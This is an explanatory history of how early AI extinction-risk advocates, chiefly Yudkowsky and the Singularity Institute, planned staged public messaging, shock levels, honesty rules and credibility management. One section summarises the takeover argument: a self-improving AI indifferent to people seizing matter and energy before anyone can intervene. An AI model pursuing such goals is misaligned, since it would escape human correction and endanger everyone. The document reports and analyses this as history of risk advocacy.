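# How advocates have warned the public about extinction from AI, and how they tried to avoid a backlash

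## The early advocates and the reactions they feared

Since the early 2000s, a small group of writers, programmers and philosophers has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. They call this an existential risk, a term that also covers any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The AI they fear is a superintelligence, one far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Many of the people they hoped to persuade knew the idea only from films, so the advocates argued at length about how much to say, to whom, and what to do if the public turned against them.

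### People and places

Much of the early discussion took place on the Extropians email list, whose members were technology enthusiasts who hoped to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind. Many were libertarians. They often discussed the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human minds arise and the future becomes unpredictable. In September 1998, the list debated it openly for two weeks. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on the concept as the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had framed it. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, thirteen did, and Vinge answered them before the list joined in.

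Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was a teenager when he took up the subject. He had not attended high school or college. He later had his own mailing list, SL4, named after the highest level on his scale of how strange a future technology a person can calmly accept. In July 2000 he and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

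The Singularity Institute was short of money in 2004. Emerson (2004), in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, asked major donors to match $10,000 for Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary" and thanked the largest giver of March and April for $7,000. MIRI (2024), in an update on its strategy, says its main work from about 2006 to 2012 was creating communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning. The best known of these is LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) reports that the site had over 100,000 visitors a month and that about 1,000 people attended the institute's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

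Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who chaired the World Transhumanist Association in 2004, brought the subject into academia. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the institute's *FHI Final Report* lists existential risk first among its research topics. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the best-known academic case for worrying about AI.

### From hastening the Singularity to warning about it

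In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted smarter-than-human machines as soon as possible, partly as protection against nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which he expected someone to turn into a weapon. In a mailing-list message that den Otter (1999) quoted in reply, he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". He was in a hurry because he expected war with nanotechnology before 2015, but thought 2020 the most realistic date for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is far more intelligent.

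In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to close that gap by finishing the AI by 2010, preferably 2005. He treated the public mainly as a potential obstacle. He hoped for "no interference from politicians" and no fad television programmes, and he advised keeping copies of the work offshore in case the project had to move to Australia or China. He planned to inform people in stages, starting with those least likely to be frightened. That August, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians list that with luck "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic".

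According to MIRI, its founders wanted to speed up AI because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", but by the April 2001 revision he was less certain what such ethics would mean for people.

Yudkowsky described how his view changed in a series of essays published in September 2008. He had believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, so nobody had reason to quarrel over who built one. His first doubt came in 2000, he writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, when he realized that if nothing was objectively right, some people would still prefer that the machine not kill them. These people presumably included Brian Atkins, who was funding SIAI. Yudkowsky began to work out how to write a morality into an AI as a fallback.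 *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) named this fallback "Friendly AI", using "Friendly" to mean benevolent. He admits in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he regarded this work as a contingency plan and still meant to start coding once the money arrived.

Eliezer Yudkowsky broke with his earlier thinking about AI in late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces the change to an unfinished science fiction story about a physical effect that forced events toward one outcome without any mind behind it. He came to see that effect, human intelligence and natural selection as processes that narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. Being such a process does not determine which range. He then concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity by converting everything within reach into generic tools, "computers without programs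 to run, stored energy without a use". In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says he decided he had to stop.

These dates are uncertain. Yudkowsky was writing about six years after the event, said he was unsure of the order and even the years, and had already accepted one correction from people who were there. Documents from the time support the outline, but they suggest that his plans changed more slowly than his views. MIRI dates its turn to alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people can live with, to around 2003. Yet in May 2004 Emerson's bulletin still explained how to "accelerate the singularity" and advertised for programmers to build the world's first general AI. SIAI did, however, now have a policy of starting no project that carried a major existential risk until it had proof that the result would be good for everyone. By June 2006 Yudkowsky (2006) was using four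 mailing lists to defend a draft paper on AI as an existential risk.

The new position was also harder to promote. In 1999 he could offer programmers a project to join, but after 2002 he could not yet honestly claim to know how to build the machine safely. He also found that AI researchers have little respect for people who come to their conferences without code. He began to worry more about being dismissed, though he never lost his older fear of government.

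### The argument for AI as an existential risk

This kind of AI predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those that best achieve its goals. That skill can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI need not care about people. Few of the goals it might have include human survival, and human values are so complicated that an AI with nearly the same values could still cause a terrible outcome. If the AI can improve its own design, it may go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone can intervene. It would then be able to take the matter and energy that people live on, and would have a reason to do so even if it didn't hate them. Whoever first builds such a machine without knowing how to give it the right goals will therefore probably kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again.

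Parts of this argument are old. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of such ideas goes back to Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, in which machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. But the advocates were slow to set out the whole argument in one place. Ben Goertzel, who was building a general AI and had held the title of SIAI's director of research, complained about this in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He had to assemble the argument himself, and called it SIAI's "Scary Idea".

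Goertzel accepted that AI might in the worst case wipe out humanity, and he found it plausible that a randomly chosen mind would be indifferent to people. He doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and survived. He also thought a sudden leap in ability very unlikely until a machine had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, a level he expected AI to reach gradually. Most of the practical disagreement depends on whether he was right about this. He proposed building weak systems and studying how they behave before deciding what to do next. That is sensible if dangerous ability arrives late and visibly, but the experiments are themselves dangerous if it can arrive early and suddenly.

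### Three feared reactions

Backlash here means a hostile reaction that a warning causes. The early advocates feared three kinds, each with a different target.

Yudkowsky expected any movement to ban AI to draw on both secular and religious opinion, and in 1999 he listed Greenpeace and televangelists among the audiences that worried him. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and expected disclosure rules or cuts in government funding instead. In April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told the reporter Declan McCullagh that he saw "a good chance" of the government interfering. Two years later, after reversing his own view of AI, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote to SL4 that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows".

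One way to avoid a ban is to keep the subject away from voters and politicians. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had drafted a regulation for safe AI at SIAI's request, objected to this approach. In *SIAI critique* he called the institute's attitude contempt for the democratic process and compared it to his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Critics ridicule people who warn about extinction from AI, most harshly by calling them a cult. Yudkowsky told McCullagh that he expected "a lot of hostile reactions" and that he tried never to point out that Einstein was mocked too, because crackpots always do. Some reactions were mild. Dechter (2013), who was trying to build an AI algorithm, wrote in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried". The journalist John Horgan was ruder. *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, in Scientific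 American, opens with his astonishment that clever people believe preposterous things, and his two examples are Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. When LessWrong published a history of the movement, *AI risk and opportunity*, one reader objected that it treated Yudkowsky as a historical figure, because outsiders already accused the group of worshipping him.

Respectability usually counters ridicule, and Bostrom's book made warnings about AI much more respectable. But a respectable argument can affect policy, so people whom the policy would restrict pay attention to it. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of the book, Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps for restricting its development to "a small set of government-approved researchers".

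Resistance from people who build AI would target the effort to slow or redirect their work. Goertzel's 2010 essay is an early example. He wrote it after commenters had swamped his blog with warnings that his project might kill everybody, one of them likening it to the Holocaust. He replied that the Scary Idea would do harm if more people believed it, because advanced AI could cure diseases and people would die if it were delayed. Goertzel was a single researcher and fairly friendly to SIAI, which he still advised and whose conferences he praised. His essay was far from an organised campaign, but it made the argument that such a campaign would need.

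The advocates could have kept the builders happy by urging them on. Yudkowsky did this in 1999, and it alarmed even technology enthusiasts. On the Extropians list that July, den Otter called his plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal" and wanted the effort to go into uploading, or copying human minds into computers. A second member added that many AI researchers did not have "our best interest in mind". Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the Singularity. If enthusiasts on a friendly list reacted this way, a general audience could well have gone further and asked for a ban.

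### What would count as success

It is easier to convince people that AI is dangerous than to change what they do, and convincing them may achieve little by itself. Goertzel believed that AI could end humanity and went on building it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, considered SIAI as a cause for donors. In a 2011 exchange that Open Philanthropy has published, GiveWell's reviewer agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that SIAI's work would help, partly because the people who ought to know better "mostly seem to ignore your arguments".

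For most of this period, the advocates measured their progress by recruits and research. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb in 1999 was that at least 1,000 people had to read an article all the way through to produce one person who would help. He expected about ten times that yield from readers already used to strange ideas about the future, which would make a small audience of them worth a much larger general one. The institute's 2011 plan put solving open problems in the theory of Friendly AI first, and finding the people and money to do so second. Its later self-assessment, *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, reports half a dozen new research associates.

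The early advocates' approach to policy changed the most. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought the best outcome was for governments to do nothing, ideally because they had not heard of the issue. Since 2023 MIRI's first objective has been an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and it treats public communication as a means to that end. Getting a senator to ask about extinction is close to the purpose of this plan, though it would have been a setback under the old one.

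## The 1999–2000 plan to inform the public in stages

*The Plan to Singularity* contains the most detailed early advice on how to tell strangers about machines that surpass people. Yudkowsky wrote it to get such a machine built, but he faced much the same difficulty as the people who later warned against AI. He had to announce "the impending end of life as we know it" and still make few enemies.

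Yudkowsky announced the plan on the Extropians list on New Year's Day 2000. The contents list in his message, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), gives the document's length as 403 kilobytes, with about 36 on "memetics strategy". A meme is an idea that spreads from person to person, and he used "memetics" to mean the craft of spreading ideas on purpose.

After SIAI opened that July, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the document saying much of it had become obsolete. He now thought a private team might write a seed AI with fewer resources, without the open-source project and new AI industry he had planned. He did not list the advice on publicity among the obsolete parts, although a small private team needs fewer supporters than an industry does. He later wrote on his website that everything he had written in 2002 or earlier was "completely obsolete".

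### Recruits first, the public last

In the first of three periods, Yudkowsky wanted only recruits: founders, funders, writers and exceptionally good programmers. He proposed to look for them among readers of the technology news site Slashdot, the cyberculture magazine Mondo 2000 and two science fiction magazines. These readers had already come across strange ideas about the future.

He called the second period the Silicon Crusade. It would begin once an institute existed to serve as a reputable "front" organisation, and it aimed to convert Silicon Valley as a whole, through articles in magazines such as Wired and through celebrities such as Eric S. Raymond, a leading advocate of open-source software. In earlier drafts he had planned to approach such people directly, but he gave that up because most of them, to preserve their sanity, ignore unsolicited contact. They would have to read an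 article, become interested and get in touch themselves, so this period also depended on published articles.

Yudkowsky planned to address the general public last, if at all, and only when that became necessary or the advocates had the resources for a public fight. He recognized that waiting for the fight to start would let opponents act first. Yet if the advocates could reach the Singularity without its becoming a "public policy" issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should". He expected the press to force the decision, because mainstream reporters would notice the subject once it was popular among technology enthusiasts. At that point, he thought, the advocates should get in first with toned-down material that readers would describe sympathetically to their friends.

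He doubted that the quiet route would work. It depended on nobody outside a minority of enthusiasts hearing of the Singularity, believing in it or passing it on, which he called "a pretty fragile situation". If the advocates did not spread the idea, someone else would, so he saw no point in censoring the advanced web pages. Likely opponents would accuse the advocates of plotting to end humanity whatever they admitted to. He also concluded that the ethics of leaving "the average guy" out was somewhat moot, because the average guy would find out eventually. But finding out eventually does not settle the ethical question, because a person who hears of the project a month before it finishes has no real chance to object.

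Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems soon spread the idea instead. On 12 March 2000, ten weeks after the plan appeared, the Washington Post reported that he was about to publish a 24-page article arguing that advanced technology threatens the human species. Joy compared the article to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. It came out in Wired, the magazine Yudkowsky had picked for winning over Silicon Valley.

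### Documents in three steps

Yudkowsky imagined a stranger reading about the Singularity in a magazine, who might lose interest, finish the article and do nothing more, or visit the web address printed with it. A first-step document is the article, television interview, or externally linked web page that reaches such a person first. Second-step documents are the pages it refers to, read by people who cared enough, or were horrified enough, to look further. Everything else on the subject is third-step material, read by long-standing members and the most persistent newcomers. He counted his essay *Staring Into the Singularity* as second-step and the plan itself as third-step, but he had not yet rewritten any of his writings to fit the scheme.

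Yudkowsky knew that this arrangement broke two professional codes: scientists should raise every objection to their own theory, and serious journalists regard telling half a story to make a better impression as a form of lying. He thought these objections would have been hard to answer in 1990, but that the web had changed this because a printed article could now include the address of a page with the rest of the story. *Memetics* (Yudkowsky, 2000) summarizes the section as ten mock commandments for the Extropians list, and the ninth is to leave the endless caveats out of the article and put them on the web pages.

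Yudkowsky's other reason for keeping the first step simple was that people retell what they read. A reader can follow a careful argument, however strange, but cannot repeat all of it to a friend, and reporters tend to quote the exciting last paragraph without the reasoning behind it. He had learned this from an author who was on his side. His advice, which is good for any cause, was to put nothing into a first-step document that would cause panic if somebody repeated only the highlights, in the wrong order.

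### Shock levels

How strange a first-step document can be depends on who reads it. Yudkowsky's 1999 scale, which gave the SL4 list its name, has five shock levels, from 0 to 4.

| Level | What the person takes calmly | Who is typically there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology already in everyday use | Most people, including most journalists and politicians |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to 100, the frontier as Wired presents it | Programmers, scientists, early adopters |
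| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, AI equal to a human, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity, superintelligence, the end of life as we know it | Yudkowsky and his allies |

*Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the pro-nanotechnology Foresight Institute, offers readers a simple way to find their own level on the scale, because lower levels seem boring and higher ones flaky.

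Yudkowsky advised writers not to present ideas more than two levels above their readers' own. A writer could therefore describe a superintelligence concretely to a science fiction fan at level 2, and discuss human-level AI with a Wired reader at level 1. For an audience at level 1 or 2, he suggested including nanotechnology and AI, and saying that nobody can foresee what smarter minds would do. He told writers to leave out godlike superintelligences and the feedback in which an AI that improves itself gets better at improving itself. If space was short, he nevertheless allowed them to raise this feedback briefly, by saying that computing speed doubles every two years and asking "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?"

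An ordinary newspaper reader starts at level 0. Two levels up, the ideas include immortality and space travel but not AI. Yudkowsky thought one cannot say much about the Singularity below level 3, and he concluded that the general public might have to jump three levels at once. The rule therefore works for people who were fairly safe to talk to anyway, but not for the audience most likely to panic.

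Yudkowsky had no evidence that two shock levels was the right number. On 6 January 2000 he was arguing with Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer who liked to open with mock disbelief and then admit that the crazy idea might be right. Broderick said that, in his decades of experience, announcing such ideas flatly makes most readers smirk and turn the page. Yudkowsky asked whether Broderick had ever seen anyone do it, and how much shock it took, "one shock level? Two shock levels?" He admitted that he could not answer the equivalent questions about his own method. He also asked whether the people who turn the page were people he cared about, or people he would rather "stayed in the dark". Losing those readers doesn't matter to a writer who wants only recruits, but it does matter when a warning needs public support.

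Others who had tried talking to strangers agreed that the amount of future shock mattered. Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, replied that far too many transhumanists either scare people away or come across as "space cadets". In the plan, Yudkowsky observed that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. If so, increasing it would bring both more recruits and more enemies, and choosing the right level could not by itself win over a hostile reader.

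It was also unclear what the scale measured. In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone used it to measure what fascinates people, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocks them. A believer in New Age ideas may be fascinated by immortality, but Yudkowsky placed such people around level minus 3 because pyramids still impressed them. Later readers took the levels as beliefs. The LessWrong post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* offers an explanation for why people's levels mostly go up, even though a rational person should not be able to predict which way his own estimates will move. In its example, an ignorant forecaster gives each of four imagined technologies a 20 per cent chance, and a better-informed one gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 per cent. Both expect 0.8 technologies on average. But if each pictures only the most likely future, the first sees none of the technologies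 and the second sees one, so the better-informed forecaster appears to have a higher shock level.

Commenters objected that the scale had always been about comfort. One compared it to standing at a cliff edge every day for a month, after which you would expect to be less afraid of heights without having learned anything new about cliffs. Anyone planning a message therefore can't assume that calm readers believe it or that badly frightened readers don't. Yudkowsky later gave a different account of why strangers balk. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* suggests that people evolved in small bands where everyone shared the same background knowledge, so a listener was rarely more than one step of reasoning away. A stranger to AI may be many steps away and needs those steps explained, which a gentler version of the conclusion does not do.

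The scale could also make it easier to ignore critics. In March 2001 a member of the Extropians list said that the group needed critics. Yudkowsky replied that the ones under discussion were no use, because they lacked the intelligence and the adaptation to future shock to do more than panic "over the basics". The next day he wrote that at some point you get so far beyond your critics that you are more likely than they are to find your own mistakes. Greg Burch, another member, answered that this might be true, but that nobody outside could distinguish it from a paranoid person's sense of invincibility. His worry was justified, because someone who treats objections as a symptom of a low shock level will dismiss people who object for good reasons along with those who are merely startled.

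### Honesty under the whole story

To keep the stages from becoming a way of lying, Yudkowsky set a main rule that he called "invariance under the whole story". A writer could leave things out for lack of space or to avoid frightening the reader, and could change the scale of what he described. But the benefits, risks, hopes, fears and moral reasoning had to stay the same when the reader learned the rest. Someone who went on to read everything should not feel that the first document was a lie. The writer also had to avoid stating anything he did not believe.

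Suppose that a supporter in 2000 drafts one claim for each step:

- For a newspaper: within a few decades people may build minds cleverer than their own, which could end poverty and disease but could also destroy us.
- For the web page that the newspaper mentions: the likeliest such mind is a program that rewrites itself, and it could outgrow us too fast for anyone to correct a mistake.
- For committed readers: the program would rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule, and would then either give everyone endless life and growth or break us up for spare atoms.

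These claims pass because a reader who reaches the third already knows from the newspaper that the outcome might be wonderful or fatal. The second claim adds a mechanism, and the third adds an enormous change of scale.

If the newspaper version left out the words "but could also destroy us," the supporter would still believe everything in it. It would fail the rule anyway, because the third document would introduce a fear that was absent from the first. Yudkowsky gave an example of another way to fail, which is to describe a group of people with improved brains who stay mortal and help with scientific advances. He did not believe in that future, and a reader who later heard of his plan to take the world apart would know that he never had. The omission is more tempting, because an editor who checked the newspaper article for errors would find none.

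The rule is demanding, and it seems to conflict with some of his other advice. He listed several ways to deal with hostile ideas about the Singularity, including corrupting them so that they no longer lead to active opposition. It is hard to see how anyone could do that while writing only what they believe.

The rule also ensures only that the speaker is sincere. In 2000 Yudkowsky could honestly tell newcomers that AI was humanity's best protection against nanotechnology, but by the end of 2002 he thought the AI he had designed would have killed everyone. Someone who had followed him through all three steps would not have been lied to, but would still have ended up with a dangerously wrong idea.

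### Feelings the writer shares, and hopes before risks

Yudkowsky knew that technology enthusiasts distrust appeals to emotion, and he told them to "Get over it." But he said writers should appeal only to feelings that they themselves act on. He wanted them to take their subject seriously and ask the audience to do the same, because pretending to be incredulous would lose the readers they wanted and wouldn't fool the fearful ones. He also wanted them to show the courage of facing the unknown, the joy of healing the world, and even the "holiness" of creating a new mind, a word that invited comparison with religion.

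He advised against offering large personal rewards, because people who think technology is unnatural will think the same of eternal life, and the promise will only confirm their suspicion. In the mock commandments, Yudkowsky told writers to offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor before immortality and wealth. Sandberg agreed about passion but cautioned that speakers should control the feeling and not turn their listeners into mere vehicles for it.

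Yudkowsky also expected a better reception if people could respond to the exciting side of the Singularity before a long discussion of its apparent drawbacks. He admitted that one could call this leading someone down the garden path. But he argued that people weigh costs against benefits partly by feeling, so a reader who has felt the benefit is better able to accept that the risk is necessary. He rejected using the reader's attachment to argue that there are no risks, which would exploit what the reader wants to believe.

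Putting the good news first is unobjectionable within a single article, and plenty of honest advocates do it. But spreading the good and bad news over several documents breaks Yudkowsky's own rule of invariance. If the hopes appear in the magazine and the risks appear on the website, people who read only the magazine don't learn about the risks. He relied on the later documents to let readers second-guess the author's judgement, but he also assumed that only some readers would look at them, so the rest would never get that chance.

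Someone who warns against AI may have to reverse the order. Yudkowsky put hope first because he was asking people to accept a risk. A speaker who wants them to refuse one has to make the danger clear early and has less use for the excitement.

### What an article with 50,000 readers might yield

Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was at best one recruit per 1,000 general readers, or one per 100 readers at level 2 or 3. An article with 50,000 general readers would then bring in at most 50 people, while 50,000 prepared readers would bring in about 500.

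He counted only people who read the article. If a magazine sells 50,000 copies and one buyer in five reads the article, the figures drop to 10 and 100. Most audiences are also mixed. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 readers are science fiction fans or similar. They would supply 50 recruits and the other 45,000 would supply 45, so a tenth of the readers would supply more than half of the recruits. This is a fair argument for starting with Analog and Slashdot and leaving newspapers until later.

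The estimate is weak. Yudkowsky derived its order of magnitude from his own website about the meaning of life, and people who seek out such a site are probably more receptive than people leafing through a magazine. He also had no corresponding figure for opponents, though one of his general rules for planning was that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you are worried about. If one reader in 10,000 took up a campaign against AI, the article would create five campaigners. If one of them were a senator or a television reporter, that person's opposition could outweigh the help of the fifty recruits.

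### Opponents and reporters, 2000–2001

On 29 August 2000 a member of the Extropians list shared an article from Reason magazine about the Turning Point Project, which opposed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Yudkowsky thought it was the first antitechnology organisation to aim specifically at the Singularity. He was unsure whether technologists should now work quietly or whether, since the Luddites already knew about them, "we can make all the noise we want".

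Under Yudkowsky's plan, silence was supposed to keep potential opponents from organising and the public from joining them. After the Turning Point Project, it could no longer keep opponents from organising. It might still have limited their public support, since a few campaigners who know about AI can do little unless they alarm many others. But the campaigners were now free to tell the story first, which was Yudkowsky's reason for not waiting too long. Eight months earlier, he had described the reasons for staying silent and for speaking, but he hadn't said how to weigh them.

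He did not think the group would decide the future. He expected neither Congress nor the public to react strongly to AI until products reached the market, or at least until someone demonstrated them in a laboratory. He was largely right about this, as broad public alarm came only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

On 19 April 2001, Wired News published an article about SIAI and its new 750-kilobyte treatise on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's plan had allowed for busy reporters, who would read only the first-step documents, and for diligent ones, who would read further and tell their readers what they made of it. He had also warned that a bad journalist could find an exciting later-stage document and build a story on it. McCullagh (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, explained the argument fairly and also read further. He took the line "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity"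 from one essay, along with Yudkowsky's remark that he did not know whether people would be upgraded or dismantled for atoms. He took the claim that Yudkowsky alone could make the effort to save the world from another essay. He also used a mailing-list message asking whether anyone had tried telling Webmind, a piece of search software facing closure, that it was about to die.

Yudkowsky (2001) replied with a different complaint in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*. He loved the headline and the summary, but thought the article said too much about him and too little about the idea. It did not explain what the Singularity was or what Friendly AI involved. He wrote that a single sentence would have helped, such as one saying that friendliness is what the AI wants, not something imposed on it. He wanted to "show them a little of the future shock", so that a reader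 who knew some cognitive science would become curious and look for more. He was still writing for the one reader in a thousand. In the part of the letter that McCullagh circulated, Yudkowsky did not object to the quotations from his essays.

Those quotations damaged the scheme more than the biography did. A newcomer who read about healing the world and then found the line about allegiance would see that the moral reasoning had changed along with the scale. Invariance is possible only if everything the author has ever published is consistent. Yudkowsky had been posting since his teens, his views were changing, and the old pages stayed online.

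The article also came before SIAI could make use of the attention. On the Extropians list that day, one member sided with an anonymous researcher whom McCullagh had quoted as saying "Call me when you have running code." Adrian Tymes agreed, and added that he had once offered to write part of the software, but Yudkowsky had asked him to wait. Yudkowsky answered that the institute had only one full-time worker, who had other priorities. In a message that another member quoted, Tymes urged him to publish all his notes at once, because the contacts of the next few days might be the project's only chance for years. The plan called for resources before addressing the general public, but only for a reputable institute before addressing Silicon Valley. Its first period was meant to find programmers like Tymes, but nobody had time to put him to work.

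Old pages continued to cause trouble for years. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), the programmer Jeff Kaufman describes talking to machine-learning researchers about the risks of superintelligence. One of them had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky, which extended to everything connected with him, including the whole effective altruism movement. The researcher cited an old page for would-be recruits, *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer*, and thought a crank had written it. Kaufman at first took it for a parody. This is one researcher's reaction, but it shows that third-step material can reach people far outside its intended audience. The staged plan was possible because any reader could find the rest of the story on the web, but this also meant that no author could control which part a reader saw first.

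### Vagueness and consent

Yudkowsky advised writers to keep a first-step document vague about how superhuman minds would help. Readers would then imagine whatever kind of help they could accept. When they learned more, they would blame their earlier picture on a failure of imagination and would not feel deceived.

Suppose a landlord tells his tenants that he is going to improve their building and that the work carries some danger. In fact he plans to demolish it and put up a better one, with a flat for each of them. He has told no lie, and his good intentions, the benefits and the people who receive them are the same in both accounts. The tenants would still have good reason to say he misled them, because they might accept repairs but refuse a demolition, and he knew they would picture repairs and relied on that.

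Yudkowsky thought scale mattered less than this. He argued in *The Singularitarian Principles* that someone who expects only rapid economic growth and an end to hunger should divide his efforts in about the same way as someone who expects the planet to become computers. If so, a recruiter loses little by leaving the computers out. That may be true when recruiting volunteers, but people who aren't volunteering also live on the planet. They have a different decision to make, and the scale of the change is most of what they need to know to make it.

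The public would not have had much say in the plan. One of its rules for steering the future was "Don't meddle", by which Yudkowsky meant that advocates should not get sidetracked into sociological or political problems. He also hoped to finish before politicians took an interest. He could defend this with his forecast that nanotechnological war was coming within a decade or so, in which case a long public debate might have led to everyone's death. But the forecast was his own, and keeping the matter out of politics also kept it away from people who might have shown him that the forecast was wrong. Hibbard objected that the designers of such a machine act for all of humanity, so law and public opinion have to be involved.

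Secrecy made some sense while the aim was to build the machine, since a few programmers could do that without anyone's permission. Stopping others from building it takes laws, and in a democracy laws need public support. MIRI now wants such laws, and it has also stopped softening the message.

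## How speakers and names gain or lose credibility

Yudkowsky's plan covered what to tell strangers, but he assumed they would listen to whoever told them. By 2010 the Singularity Institute had a widely read website and a yearly conference, and some people who shared its worries had come to see its staff as a liability. That August a mathematics graduate student who wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that an unconvincing advocate can make human extinction more likely.

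### How a bad advocate could raise the risk

Multifoliaterose wanted more people to think seriously about existential risk, but talking to people persuades them only if they find the speaker and the claims believable. When a speaker says something unbelievable, he argued, listeners think less of the claim and of anything else they associate with the speaker. He took this idea from the blogger Yvain, who had compared the mind to a website where readers vote posts up and down. For example, an allergy slightly lowers someone's opinion of cats, and a witty remark by Richard Dawkins slightly raises their opinion of atheism. Listeners who know that an unbelievable speaker campaigns against existential risk may therefore think less of the campaign.

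He thought listeners react most strongly when a claim looks like a bid for status, because people are quick to suspect anyone who seems to want more status than they deserve. He also expected the damage to spread, since people who have never heard the speaker may avoid the subject for fear of being linked with claims that others find absurd. An advocate could do this harm even if the claims about AI were true.

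Multifoliaterose gave the example of Yudkowsky, who had said that if a meteorite hit him, SIAI's president Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Readers could easily take this to mean that Yudkowsky's work mattered more than almost anyone else's, and they had no way of checking whether it did. Multifoliaterose concluded that donations to SIAI did more harm than good on average, and advised donors to withhold their money until the institute made its staff more careful.

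His evidence was thin. He had met many clever people in graduate school, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him. That supports the first step of the argument, but it does not show that they came to care less about extinction, since most of them presumably cared little already. The more plausible loss comes later, when someone who has dismissed the subject refuses to listen to a better speaker. The researcher whom Jeff Kaufman met had a low opinion of everything connected with Yudkowsky, and had partly reached that point.

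### Replies and second thoughts

According to the post, Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at SIAI, agreed that the institute had done the cause some harm but thought its net effect was positive. As multifoliaterose understood him, Vassar thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth having. Multifoliaterose said he might have misunderstood and asked Vassar to state his position publicly. If he understood correctly, the argument is poor, because most people who say the planet's safety depends on them are wrong, and a sensible listener with little time to spare has good reason to stop listening.

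A commenter made a better case for bluntness, arguing that remarks suited to one audience can drive away another that matters more, and that some of SIAI's supporters had come because of the ideas that repelled other people. The commenter added that hiding those ideas would not work for long, because an institute that asks for donations will eventually be asked whether it thinks its work is the most valuable in the world. It can hardly reply that the evidence would not convince a typical smart person. Multifoliaterose answered that organisations normally reveal some things only when asked. He also said he disagreed with Yudkowsky about the value of the work, so he saw no benefit to weigh against the damage.

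Another commenter attributed part of the hostility to a difference in ethics. SIAI's supporters gave enormous weight to people who might live in the distant future, and by that standard their own work mattered far more than feeding the hungry. Most people do not share the standard and resent having their own efforts judged by it, much as meat-eaters can resent vegetarians. Because the disagreement is about ethics, more modest wording would not remove it.

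Vladimir Nesov objected that people cannot choose how confident they are, so changing how confident they appear "is equivalent to lying". Multifoliaterose replied that October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, that a speaker who gives the reasons first sounds less sure than one who opens with the conclusion, though neither is lying. This reply seems right, and giving the reasons first also satisfies Yudkowsky's old rule that nothing essential should change when the reader learns the rest.

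The October post mainly lists eight mistakes that had damaged its author's credibility. He had begun his criticisms during the Singularity Summit, when SIAI's staff were too busy to answer, and some readers took this for an ambush. He had offered almost no praise, stated his very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving his reasons, and brought up charities for poor countries, which convinced readers that he was campaigning for those instead. He had also shown no draft to anyone at SIAI. When he talked at length with Shulman afterwards, he found that he had misunderstood some of the institute's policies and had not known about some of its useful work.

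His experience supports his theory fairly well, since readers who thought he had an agenda discounted what he wrote, even the parts that were correct. It also suggests that patient conversation can restore lost credibility, though few advocates have that much time for every listener. In February 2014 he added a note to the original post saying that he still considered his concerns legitimate, but that they had mattered less than he had thought because his picture of SIAI had been somewhat unrepresentative. He no longer applied the criticisms to MIRI.

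### An illustrative model

Suppose that a share c of an audience leaves a talk more concerned about existential risk, each by g units, and that everyone else becomes less receptive, each by l units. The average change per listener is cg − (1 − c)l, which is positive when c is greater than l/(g + l).

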